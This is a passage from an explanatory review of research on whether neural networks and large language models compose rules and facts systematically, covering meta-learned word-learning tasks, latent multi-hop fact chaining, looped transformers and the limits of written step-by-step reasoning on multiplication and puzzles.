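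Accuracy also depended on which colour the held-out word named. Lake suggested shuffling the order of the study examples, in case the fixed order was unlucky. This helped, but the differences between colours remained.

| Held-out colour | Examples in fixed order | Examples shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 16% | 41% |
| Pink | 38% | 67% |
| Purple | 50% | 69% |
| Red | 54% | 76% |
| Blue | 56% | 60% |
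| Green | 62% | 73% |

A rule with a slot for any colour would work equally well for yellow and green. The model handles both colours, but its weights process them differently, so it has at best an approximation of the rule.

### Rules that training left out

Goodale and Mascarenhas next changed "three times" to mean other numbers of repetitions. Every function in training had returned between two and eight circles. The model could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, with accuracy dropping as the number rose, but not once or nine times. It couldn't even copy the study examples for those last two rules, although the answers were in its input.

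The two failures probably have different causes. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, found that their copy of the model ends its answer after eight circles with a probability of at least 98%, even when the correct answer continues. The failure to repeat nine times is therefore a failure of length, a limit that Lake and Baroni stated. For rules that should return one circle, the model mostly returned two, the fewest that any function in its training had returned.

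Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new models without any rules of length four, and these couldn't reliably learn to repeat a colour four times. This failure is harder to excuse because the training data included lengths three and five, and someone who understood "repeat" as an operation that takes a number should be able to fill in the gap.

Lake and Baroni do have evidence of success with new rules. They found 26 rules that had never occurred in training, and their models applied them correctly over 99% of the time. But each of these rules returned eight circles, the maximum, so its arguments could only be single words. The model could then take the pattern from a study example and put in new colours. Willkomm and colleagues found the same ability and looked for its edge:

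- When they joined a familiar left-hand side of a rule to a familiar but longer right-hand side that had never gone with it, accuracy was 95%, against 96% for pairings that had occurred in training.
- When they changed something that all the training languages had in common, such as putting the function word first, giving it three arguments or letting it ignore one, accuracy was between 13% and 45%, although the examples showed the new rule just as often.

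(Tang, Lake and Jazayeri's smaller model, which routed colours by position, also failed when the function symbol moved to the front.)

### How new were the test languages?

Lake and Baroni tested their models on 200 further languages set aside for validation, where the average run scored 95.3%. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) compared these with the training languages, ignoring which word had which meaning. In 179 of the 200, the three functions had already occurred together in training. Willkomm and colleagues later counted 178, and found only one language with a form of rule missing from training. Scores on this set therefore mostly measure whether the model can attach new labels to familiar structures. The language that people saw was a fairer test, because Lake and Baroni had excluded it and every relabelled version of it from training.

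Woydt and colleagues also looked at the languages where the model did worst. In one, it answered correctly only 41% of the time over ten attempts at each query. The language had a word for "twice" and a word for "three times", and the only example of "twice" combined the two, turning one colour into six circles. The model kept treating "twice" as "three times", although the example would then have shown nine circles. Willkomm and colleagues tested five models on this language and got 37% to 42%. One of the five had trained only on correct answers, so training on human errors doesn't explain the failure.

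Woydt and colleagues care more about the kind of mistakes a model makes than about how many it makes. A system that misunderstands a rule and applies its misunderstanding everywhere is still systematic, but the model sometimes grouped the same form of query in one way and sometimes in another. They blame the training, in which the model had to produce its answer at once, without a chance to form a hypothesis, check it against the examples and correct it. In their view, a network needs such a loop, and symbolic representations for the loop to work on, before it can learn compositional skills reliably.

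### Right about the parts, wrong about the whole

Willkomm and colleagues' most damaging test stays within the training range in every respect they could identify. It uses two function words, here f and g. The word f swaps whatever is on either side of it, and g keeps the order. In the language below, g combines with its neighbours before f applies.

In the query "a f b g c f d", a, b, c and d name four colours. Since g keeps b and c together, the two f's reverse three blocks: a, then b with c, then d. The answer is d b c a. The model got all queries of this kind wrong. About 80% of the time, it answered as if g were another f, which here gives d c b a.

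The model was perfect on queries of the same length that used only f. It could copy all the study examples, which showed f and g on their own and in both two-step combinations. The researchers checked that these examples allowed only one answer to each query. When they split the problem into an inner expression and a last step and asked about each separately, the model got both right in 98.8% of cases. A version trained only on correct answers failed in the same way.

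Lake and Baroni's proviso about unfamiliar languages doesn't cover this result. A defender could add such queries to the training data, and the model would probably learn them. Willkomm and colleagues reply that this would teach the model one more structure but not how to derive the next one. They suggest training on a wider range of languages to see whether the failure disappears or only moves to longer combinations, which could settle the matter. *Compositional-ARC* (2025), which applies the method to puzzles about shapes on a grid, offers a hint. Willkomm and colleagues note that when its training left out examples of two-step combinations, accuracy on three-step ones dropped from 87% to 21%.

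More study examples didn't always help either. The accuracy of a transformer trained with 15 examples per language fell from 88% to 41% when the number of examples at test rose from 25 to 40. Longer inputs may explain part of the drop, but extra examples should help a learner that infers rules, or at least not hurt it.

### Would people do better?

None of the critics tried their new tests on people. Goodale and Mascarenhas admit that people might fail in the same places, though they strongly suspect otherwise, and Willkomm and colleagues say that human performance on their new rule forms and on the f and g queries is unknown. This matters because Lake and Baroni claimed that their model is as systematic as people, and people got a fifth of the original answers wrong. Many people might get "a f b g c f d" wrong, but they seem much less likely to do four times worse with yellow than with green,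 or to learn "three times" and "five times" but not "four times". Without human results, the critics have shown that the model doesn't follow its rules consistently, but not that it is less consistent than people.

### Was behaviour the question?

Goodale and Mascarenhas have a separate objection that would stand even if the model had passed every test. Like Fodor and Pylyshyn, they want an explanation of systematicity, but Lake and Baroni offer only evidence about what one network does. They say symbolic systems explain systematicity by default, a claim Aizawa disputes.

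Woydt and colleagues agree that a single systematic network would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, but think that a training method that reliably produced such networks would. On this view, the behavioural failures are directly relevant to the argument, and so is the variation between Lake and Baroni's training runs, not all of which succeeded.

The method does suggest an explanation, which is that practice makes a mind systematic. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, develop the idea. Ordinary training never asks a network to use a new word in a new combination, so its failure to do so shows little about what it could learn. Children, by contrast, may often have to use a word soon after they first hear it. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* adds some support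 from a different task, in which a network trained by meta-learning generalised to new combinations of colours and animals. Like people, it did better when the examples came in blocks than when they were mixed. (Lake and others take up the place of symbols more generally in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025).)

Irie and Lake don't discuss the critics' tests, but they concede the main limitation, that a network practised in one kind of composition probably won't transfer the skill to a very different kind. They also know of no successful model that trained on anything like a child's experience. Another difficulty for the explanation is that the practice languages came from a program that applies symbolic rules. The network therefore learned systematicity from a system that already had it, and children would need a source of their own.

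### Large language models on the same task

Irie and Lake point out that ordinary text often introduces a new term and then uses it in new phrases, which may give a large language model some of the same practice without anyone designing it.

Lake and Baroni tried GPT-4 on their test in 2023. It scored 58% when they sorted the examples from short to long and asked all ten queries at once, which revealed something about the length of the answers. Asking the queries one at a time lowered the score to 39%, and putting the examples and queries in random order lowered it to 14%. Adding five complete practice languages to the prompt didn't help, and the best score with them was 33%. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so we can't infer from these scores how a large model would do now. The sensitivity to order is still worth testing, because the small model that had practised on 100,000 languages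 showed it too.

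## How many facts can a language model chain without writing anything down?

Lake and Baroni's transformer got its rules from the prompt. A large language model also stores many facts in its weights, and a question that needs two of them tests whether the model can combine them. For example, the answer to "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" depends on two facts, that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse is Yoko Ono. Each fact is one hop, and Lennon, whom the question doesn't name, is the bridge entity.

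In the test, the model must answer immediately, without writing any steps, so both lookups must happen inside its layers. Researchers call this latent reasoning.

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without taking two steps. Many web pages mention "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together, so the model may simply associate the two. It can also answer wrongly even if it is able to take two steps, because it may not know one of the facts or may have learned it in an unusual way. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) warn against overlooking either possibility in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

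### The compositionality gap

In 2023, Ofir Press and colleagues proposed the compositionality gap, which measures how often a model fails to combine facts it knows. It is the share of two-hop questions the model gets wrong, counting only those for which it can answer both one-hop questions. If a model knows both facts for 100 questions and gets 60 of the combined questions right, the gap is 40%. According to Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, the gap persisted in models with up to 175 billion parameters.

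This measure doesn't exclude memorised answers. Boshi Wang and colleagues did that in 2024 by training small transformers from scratch on invented facts. The training data contained every fact on its own and many two-hop questions. The models soon memorised all of it, and after far more training they began to answer two-hop questions that they had never seen. (Researchers call such a late jump grokking.)

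The new ability worked only within the training distribution. The models could chain practised facts, meaning those that had already appeared in some other two-hop question. They could perfectly recall isolated facts, which had appeared only on their own, but couldn't use them in a chain.

### Why the second fact is out of reach

The usual explanation depends on where a transformer keeps its facts. Earlier research suggests that each fact sits mostly in the feed-forward networks of a few neighbouring layers. For the question about "Imagine", a single pass has to go like this:

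1. The early layers combine "performer" with "Imagine" and retrieve Lennon.
2. The later layers combine Lennon with "spouse" and retrieve Ono.

The layers run in a fixed order, and each has its own weights. Suppose the model identifies Lennon in layer 20, but the fact about his marriage is in layer 10. Layer 10 has already run by then, so the model can't use it to look up his spouse in the same pass.

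Ordinary training does little to make a model store a fact in later layers as well as early ones. When the text says "John Lennon's spouse", the name is there from the start, so an early layer can look up the fact. Training on a two-hop question does push the model to store facts again in later layers, but only the facts in that question.

Eden Biran and colleagues found direct evidence for this account in 2024. They took a vector from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one and let the model continue. This produced the right answer to up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, so in those cases the model had the fact it needed.

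In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts, 5% of them isolated, and 273,600 two-hop questions. It learned to chain an isolated fact followed by a practised one, but only late in training. When the isolated fact came second, the model's accuracy stayed near chance however long they trained it.

The layer account predicts this asymmetry. The early layers look up the first fact as they would for a one-hop question, so it can be any fact. The later layers have learned to look up only practised facts.

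Zhang and colleagues could decode the bridge entity from the model's internal activations by layer 5. The answer to a one-hop question was also present by layer 5, and a linear map accounted for nearly everything the remaining layers did to it. Those layers had learned to pass on an answer rather than look one up. When the researchers trained the upper layers further on the isolated facts, presented as internal vectors instead of tokens, performance on the failing cases improved substantially.

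### Teaching new facts to existing models

Small transformers trained on codes might have little in common with real language models, so Balesni and colleagues trained existing models, including GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on new facts in plain English. They invented 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and worded each fact 30 ways. For 450 of the chains, they also trained the models on the two-hop question and its answer, as examples of the task.

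On the other 243 chains, the models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them in writing. Without written steps, they did no better than chance.

If storage order were the only problem, about half the chains should have worked by chance, because two facts stored at random depths are in the right order half the time. Balesni and colleagues also tried to ensure the right order by training the first fact of each chain into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second into higher ones, but the model still failed.

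They suspect that the model represents a name differently when producing it than when reading it. The model learns to produce "Hay" when it learns whom Russ married, but it reads "Hay" when it learns where Hay was born. The result of the first lookup may therefore be a poor starting point for the second. This fits what Zhang and colleagues saw in the upper layers.

The models did much better when only one of the facts was new. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 facts linking fictional people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created Nadia's favourite language, which required combining the new fact with what the model had already learned about Scala. It was right about 20% of the time. Since it could recall the real-world facts only 65% of the time, it combined the two facts in roughly a third of the cases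 where it had both.

No training text could have contained these answers, so a language model can chain two facts latently. The combination that worked, a new fact followed by an established one, is also the one Zhang and colleagues' model could learn. A language model trained on ordinary text has presumably had plenty of practice using well-known facts about Scala as the second step of a chain.

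### How much does the training text decide?

Karmim and colleagues controlled all the training text by inventing 100,000 people, each with six attributes, a closest friend and an enemy, and training models of up to 774 million parameters from scratch. Even when the models got 97% of one-hop questions right, they got about 1% of two-hop questions right, such as "What is the birthday of this person's closest friend?"

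The researchers then added two-hop sentences about some of the people to the text, in nine combinations of formats. With the best combination, two-hop accuracy reached 76% for people who appeared in such sentences but stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone else. Three-hop accuracy never rose above 2%.

A sentence that gives the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend may contain the answer to a later question, so part of the 76% could be recall. Karmim and colleagues think that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. They conclude that a model must see a person in some two-hop context before it can reason about that person in two hops.

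That conclusion is too strong. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got an ordinary eight-layer transformer to chain isolated facts perfectly by changing only how the training data presented them. They showed the model every fact both in its usual form and with a placeholder token that moved the relation to the position the second relation occupies in a two-hop question. The isolated facts still never appeared in a two-hop question during training.

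The trick failed when only the isolated facts appeared in the new format, and when the training data had no two-hop questions. The model apparently had to be trained on practised and isolated facts in the same form before it treated them alike. Venuto and Venuto tested only two hops and invented facts, and ordinary text doesn't contain the placeholders. But their result shows that the architecture can chain isolated facts, which ordinary training usually fails to teach.

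### When the facts are in the prompt

Allen-Zhu (2025) found in *Physics of Language Models* that models trained from scratch on up to two trillion tokens of text could barely chain two facts given in the prompt. These should have been easier to use than facts in the weights, because attention heads in every layer can reach them.

The prompt gave three people's birth years, then linked three other people to them in sentences such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and ended by asking for Bob's year. Nearly all of the 64 models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, scored within five percentage points of the one-third expected from guessing among the three years. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, which is what a model would score if it solved a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest. Most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens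 of unrelated text.

All the models answered almost perfectly when the prompt stated the person's year directly. The layer account can't explain this failure, since the models didn't have to recall anything from their weights. They hadn't learned the skill yet. They had also only been pretrained on web text, and each of the 8-billion-parameter runs cost about $100,000, so few researchers can afford to check how much more training the skill would take.

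### What the largest models can do

Much larger models can chain facts stored in their weights. One test uses questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Longer chains add facts about Nobel Prize and Oscar winners, or about the order in which US states joined the union.

The test is designed to block obvious shortcuts. The facts in a chain are mostly unrelated, so a web page is unlikely to give the combined answer. Each type of question has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would succeed less than 5% of the time. The test also avoids phrases such as "the 17th US president", because a model can treat that as another name for Andrew Johnson and skip a hop.

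| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models tested were at or near chance on four hops. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. Using better-known facts raised Opus 4's score on two hops from 31% to 52% but slightly lowered Gemini 3 Pro's.

Gemini 3 Pro's scores are somewhat uncertain because users can't switch off its written reasoning. The test worked around this by starting the model's reply for it and marking any reply that contained reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning took place without appearing in the reply.

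The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. This filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. He and colleagues proved that filler makes a transformer's computation wider but not deeper, so the gain must come from work done in parallel, such as looking up several candidate facts at once. When a model could answer a question only with filler, then, lack of depth can't have been the obstacle.

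Another version of the test put all the facts in the prompt, with a table for each hop that listed every possible answer. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. So a large model can do four lookups in a row in a single pass, at least when they only require matching text. Recalling each fact from the weights at the right moment seems to be the harder part.

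Models are also better at looking up facts in parallel than in sequence. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to compose facts without written steps. His example was adding uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered this correctly in all 128 attempts. The two lookups don't depend on each other, so only the addition has to come after them.

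Gao's harder question is which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age plus the number of faces on a cube. A model can't look up the element until it has the sum. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the researcher Rohan Subramani soon compared it with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Subramani gave the models 24 prompts, mostly multi-hop questions, and told them to give the final answer immediately. According to OpenAI's interface, neither model used any reasoning tokens.

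Four of the questions end with the same three steps. The model has to find the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The questions differ in how many steps come before these. One names the city, Belgrade, and another describes it as the capital furthest down the Danube. The two longer ones also describe the Danube, either as the longest river through Ulm or as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace.

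| Starting point | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Albert Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two to three. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts.

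These samples are small. Each model gave 540 answers, but 50 answers to one question only show how reliably a model answers that question, not how well it would answer others of the same length. The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be due to chance. Subramani also says that the hop counts in the charts may be off by one.

The models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, because Subramani made up many of the questions. Guessing is harder to rule out. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, which leaves only a handful of elements to choose from, so Astra's 20% on the longest chain could be luck. Luck can't explain its 100% on the shortest chain, and Sol's scores show that guessing alone gets few answers right. Subramani acknowledges that Astra may also have skipped some of the steps.

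Subramani ran the test because of early signs that Astra could solve, without writing anything down, competition mathematics problems that take people about 30 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems that take people two to three minutes. Subramani at first suspected that the problems had been in Astra's training data, but dropped the idea after seeing the results on the new questions. Astra still fails on chains that a person who knew the facts could work out in under two minutes.

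### Using the same layers twice

One possible reason for Astra's improvement is a switch to a looped transformer, which reuses its layers within a single pass. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains the idea with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model released in July 2026. It runs each token through its 22 layers twice, which takes about as much computation as 44 separate layers but requires storing the weights of only 22.

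Looping should help a model chain facts because it runs the early layers again. Suppose Nanbeige stores the fact about Lennon's marriage in layer 5 and identifies Lennon as the subject of the question in layer 12. In an ordinary transformer, layer 5 would already have run and could not use that result. Nanbeige runs layer 5 again as the 27th step, when the residual stream already contains a representation of Lennon.

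Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing their eight separate layers with four layers used twice.

| First fact | Second fact | Eight separate layers | Four layers used twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect in the end | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

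On facts in ordinary language from the database Wikidata, the looped models scored 62% to 66% when both facts were isolated.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast. A four-layer model that ran through its layers twice learned to chain isolated facts, while an eight-layer model without loops never did, although it did the same amount of computation. The looped model learned faster when it was trained with more loops.

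They also tried much longer chains, starting with two hops and adding one each time the model mastered the previous length. A model trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 hops. It did poorly on longer chains with eight loops, but could follow up to 24 hops when given extra loops at test time. The early lengths were by far the hardest. One model needed over 1.3 million training steps to master four hops and relatively few more to reach 19, as if it had found a rule it could keep applying.

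Too many loops made the models worse. As a model looped, the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer grew, peaked and then shrank, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. The lead was also smaller on longer chains, so a smaller decline could erase it. Varying the number of loops during training slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and models trained this way got no better at long chains beyond about 15 loops. Stopping once the prediction had settled and the model was confident in it helped the model choose how long to loop.

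Looping doesn't always solve the two-hop problem, either. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test where the isolated facts and the practised facts were about entirely different entities. Its looped transformer got 71.1% of new two-hop questions right for the practised set but only 8.3% for the isolated set.

The first loop identified the bridge entity with near certainty, so that step wasn't the problem. But the vector it output had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the entity's embedding, and the layers had learned to take embeddings as input at the start of a pass. Fu and colleagues then mixed the correct embedding into that vector, without further training. With a roughly equal mix, accuracy on both sets came close to 100%.

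This is the format problem that Balesni and colleagues suspected in ordinary models, tested directly here. Fu and colleagues built on this result with DiscoLoop, a design that adds an embedding of the model's current best guess after each loop.

### Does looping explain Astra?

Before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model used looping. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, writes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues responded that the company had limited its use of the technique. Pachocki also said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and promised more details later.

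Raschka points out that this statement doesn't confirm looping, since it would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers. Raschka thinks that Astra probably uses loops, but that better training methods and data account for most of its progress.

Subramani gives looping more weight. Even with a modest total depth, a looped model can retrieve facts from its early layers several times, and it can carry a whole vector from one loop to the next, whereas a written step passes on only a token. The experiment by Kohli and colleagues supports this, since their looped and ordinary models had the same depth but only the looped one could chain isolated facts. But two-hop scores had already risen from GPT-4's 9.7% to Gemini 3 Pro's 60% before Astra appeared, and Venuto and Venuto showed that, in a small model, changing the training data can have the same effect as adding loops.

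Comparing Astra with Sol can't settle this because they differ in too many ways. Settling it would require comparing two large models with the same training data and total depth, one with loops and one without, and OpenAI has published no such comparison.

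## Does writing out the steps make up for the limits of a single pass?

The models that Balesni and colleagues trained on invented facts could not chain two new facts silently, but they usually could when they wrote the steps down. A long multiplication shows what the writing adds. To work out 7 × 49:

1. 7 × 9 = 63. Write 3 and carry 6.
2. 7 × 4 = 28. Add the carried 6 to get 34.
3. Put 34 in front of 3 to get 343.

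A model that answers immediately must do nearly all of this in one pass, because even the first digit of 343 depends on the carry. Writing the steps gives it the extra serial passes that the theorems about depth require, and keeps each result in the text at its own position. In step 2, an attention head can find the carried 6 by matching a query with a key, just as an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of a word.

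Writing out the steps also removes small errors. A model can only write whole tokens, so if its internal vector is slightly different from the vector for 6, it still writes 6 and the error isn't carried forward. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, count this as an advantage of reasoning in tokens over reasoning in vectors. A larger error makes the model write 5, and every later step that looks up the carry gets the wrong number.

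### Multiplication in 2023

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) is the best-known case against the idea that written steps are enough. It represents each problem as a computation graph, in which every number is a point and arrows run from an operation's inputs to its result. For 7 × 49, the graph starts from 7, 4 and 9 and passes through 63, 28 and the carry to reach 343. The length of the longest path measures how many steps must happen in order, and the number of points divided by that length roughly measures how much must happen in parallel.

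They used three tasks: multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the highest sum without taking two neighbours. All three went the same way. This is how often models got multiplications right with a few solved problems in the prompt but no working shown:

| Size of problem | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 digits × 2 digits | 98% | 99% | 88% |
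| 3 × 3 | 56% | 58% | 9% |
| 4 × 4 | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 × 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 59% on three-digit multiplication and 4% on four-digit when the prompt contained no solved problems. Adding fully worked examples, which they called scratchpads, raised the three-digit score to 92%, but even with them, accuracy on the largest problems stayed near zero.

More training didn't fix this. The researchers trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications of up to four digits by two. It became nearly perfect on the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. The same happened with a version trained on worked steps for problems of up to three digits by two. They kept one model training for 420,000 steps, at a cost of $50,000, to see whether it would eventually learn the rule, but it did not.

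Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers match parts of computation graphs they have seen in training. A model that has often met the steps of 7 × 49 can reuse them in 7 × 349. Parts of a problem's graph appeared much more often in the training data when the trained GPT-3 got the problem right than when it got it wrong. The version trained on worked steps had never practised four-digit by two-digit problems, and 82.3% of its correct answers to them had at least one mistake in the written working. GPT-4 got the first two digits of five-digit products right 98% of the time and the last digit practically always, though it almost never got the whole product. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors.

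The mistakes in the written steps are the strongest part of this evidence, because a system that follows its own steps should not reach the right answer through wrong ones. The counts of familiar stretches are weaker evidence. They show a correlation, and a compositional system would also reuse familiar pieces, as everyone who multiplies by hand reuses 7 × 9 = 63. But in a compositional system those pieces should still work in a longer problem, and for GPT-3 they didn't.

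### The same tasks two years later

Raju and Netrapalli gave multiplication and the list problem to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, models from 2025 that write long reasoning before they answer. In one test the models multiplied 7,869 by longer and longer numbers. Accuracy was close to perfect for short problems but fell towards zero as the numbers grew, so the limit was higher but still there.

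Raju and Netrapalli explain the slide by noise in attention. At each step a head should use only two or three tokens, but its matrices are slightly off, so irrelevant tokens leak in. The errors add up over the text, and the model writes a wrong token when their sum crosses a threshold. If there are two directions in which the sum can drift, their formula for accuracy at length c becomes

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²))

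where r measures the noise. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A model that made independent mistakes at a constant rate would show a different curve, which fits their data poorly. Their formula fitted nearly all of eight tasks, and they take this as a sign that the models have the compositional ability but carry it out noisily.

A good fit doesn't identify the cause, especially when the two parameters can change with every model and prompt. Their other test is more convincing. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to treat numbers as polynomials, so that 7,869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, which tags each digit with its place. With the tags, Flash beat the stronger Pro model given an ordinary prompt. The tags shouldn't help that much if the model lacked the procedure altogether.

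However, the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition and worked once the prompt prescribed a method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, noise alone doesn't explain the errors, because a system with one rule for addition would use it at every length.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple made a similar case with puzzles. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four that can grow as large as one likes:

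- In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. It takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue pieces on a line swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
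- In Blocks World, a player rearranges stacks of blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compares models that write long reasoning with versions of the same models that don't, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode. On easy puzzles the plain versions did as well or better. On medium ones the reasoning versions did better, and on hard ones both scored zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well under their output limit.

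Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help, and the models failed at about the same puzzle size. The length of the solution didn't predict failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web.

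Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment mostly written by Claude Opus. Some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, since six or more pairs can't cross in a boat for three, but the models were marked wrong for not solving them. Lawsen also argued that the Hanoi answers ran into output limits. At about ten tokens a move, 13 disks take some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models could output. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen admits there were too few trials for firm statistics.

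Lawsen was right about River Crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues cut those puzzles to fewer than six pairs and the Hanoi puzzles to at most 12 disks. His point about length explains much less. Eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. He suggests that models choose to stop early to save space, but that would leave an unfinished list of moves, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found that on eight disks the first illegal move came at around move 40 of 255.

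Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so the model didn't have to write long answers, but it still had trouble at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks on and often repeating cycles of legal moves. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model handled 100 pairs with a four-person boat, which can take 200 moves but is easy because the same safe pattern repeats. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a three-person boat, where few routes work.

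Both sides can use the program for 15 disks as evidence. It shows that the models have the rule in some form, though textbooks print this program so often that the models may simply recall it. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the program doesn't show the models can carry out the steps themselves, just as a teacher who sets integrals by hand doesn't want to see software solve them. Raju and Netrapalli's version of the puzzle supports a middle position, that models can apply a rule but not hundreds of times without a mistake. They gave each model a rule that requires no planning. The number of the disk to move is the position, counting from the right, of the last 1 in the move number's binary form. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so it moves disk 3. Accuracy still collapsed on long runs.

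### What newer models do without tools

More recent models get further before they fail. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 were the only models to get through the fourth difficulty level of the Tower of Hanoi. Only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth level of a puzzle about measuring water by pouring it between jugs, and no model solved the fifth.

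Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a task that no training text could contain. A hidden rule is a list of terms, each a set of three switches out of 12. A term is on in an example if the example includes that term and all three of its switches are on. The example's label is 1 if an odd number of terms are on. The model has to name the next term from the terms found so far and 32 labelled examples. There are 220 possible sets of three, so a random guess is right once in 220 times.

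The models could reason at length in writing. In some of the runs they could also write and run code.

| Terms already known | Sol, no code | Opus, no code | Sol with code | Opus with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Koplow and colleagues call the number of known terms "depth", but the name is misleading. The prompt supplies all the earlier terms, and a solver can check them in any order, so the task requires a lot of bookkeeping rather than a long chain of dependent steps. With 127 known terms, each example includes about 64 of them, and one wrong check flips the label. A model that got 99% of the checks right would get the label right only about 64% of the time. The results show that even strong models with written reasoning can't keep thousands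 of small checks in order, but they are weak evidence about whether the models can combine ideas.

To find out which part of the coding helped, the researchers tested two smaller models. They let each model solve one step with code, left its working program and the output in the text, and then stopped it from running anything. On the next step, with up to three chances to revise, the models scored 0.4% or less, about what guessing gives. So having the right program in view didn't help the models when they had to execute it in writing.

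### Attention, training or the whole system?

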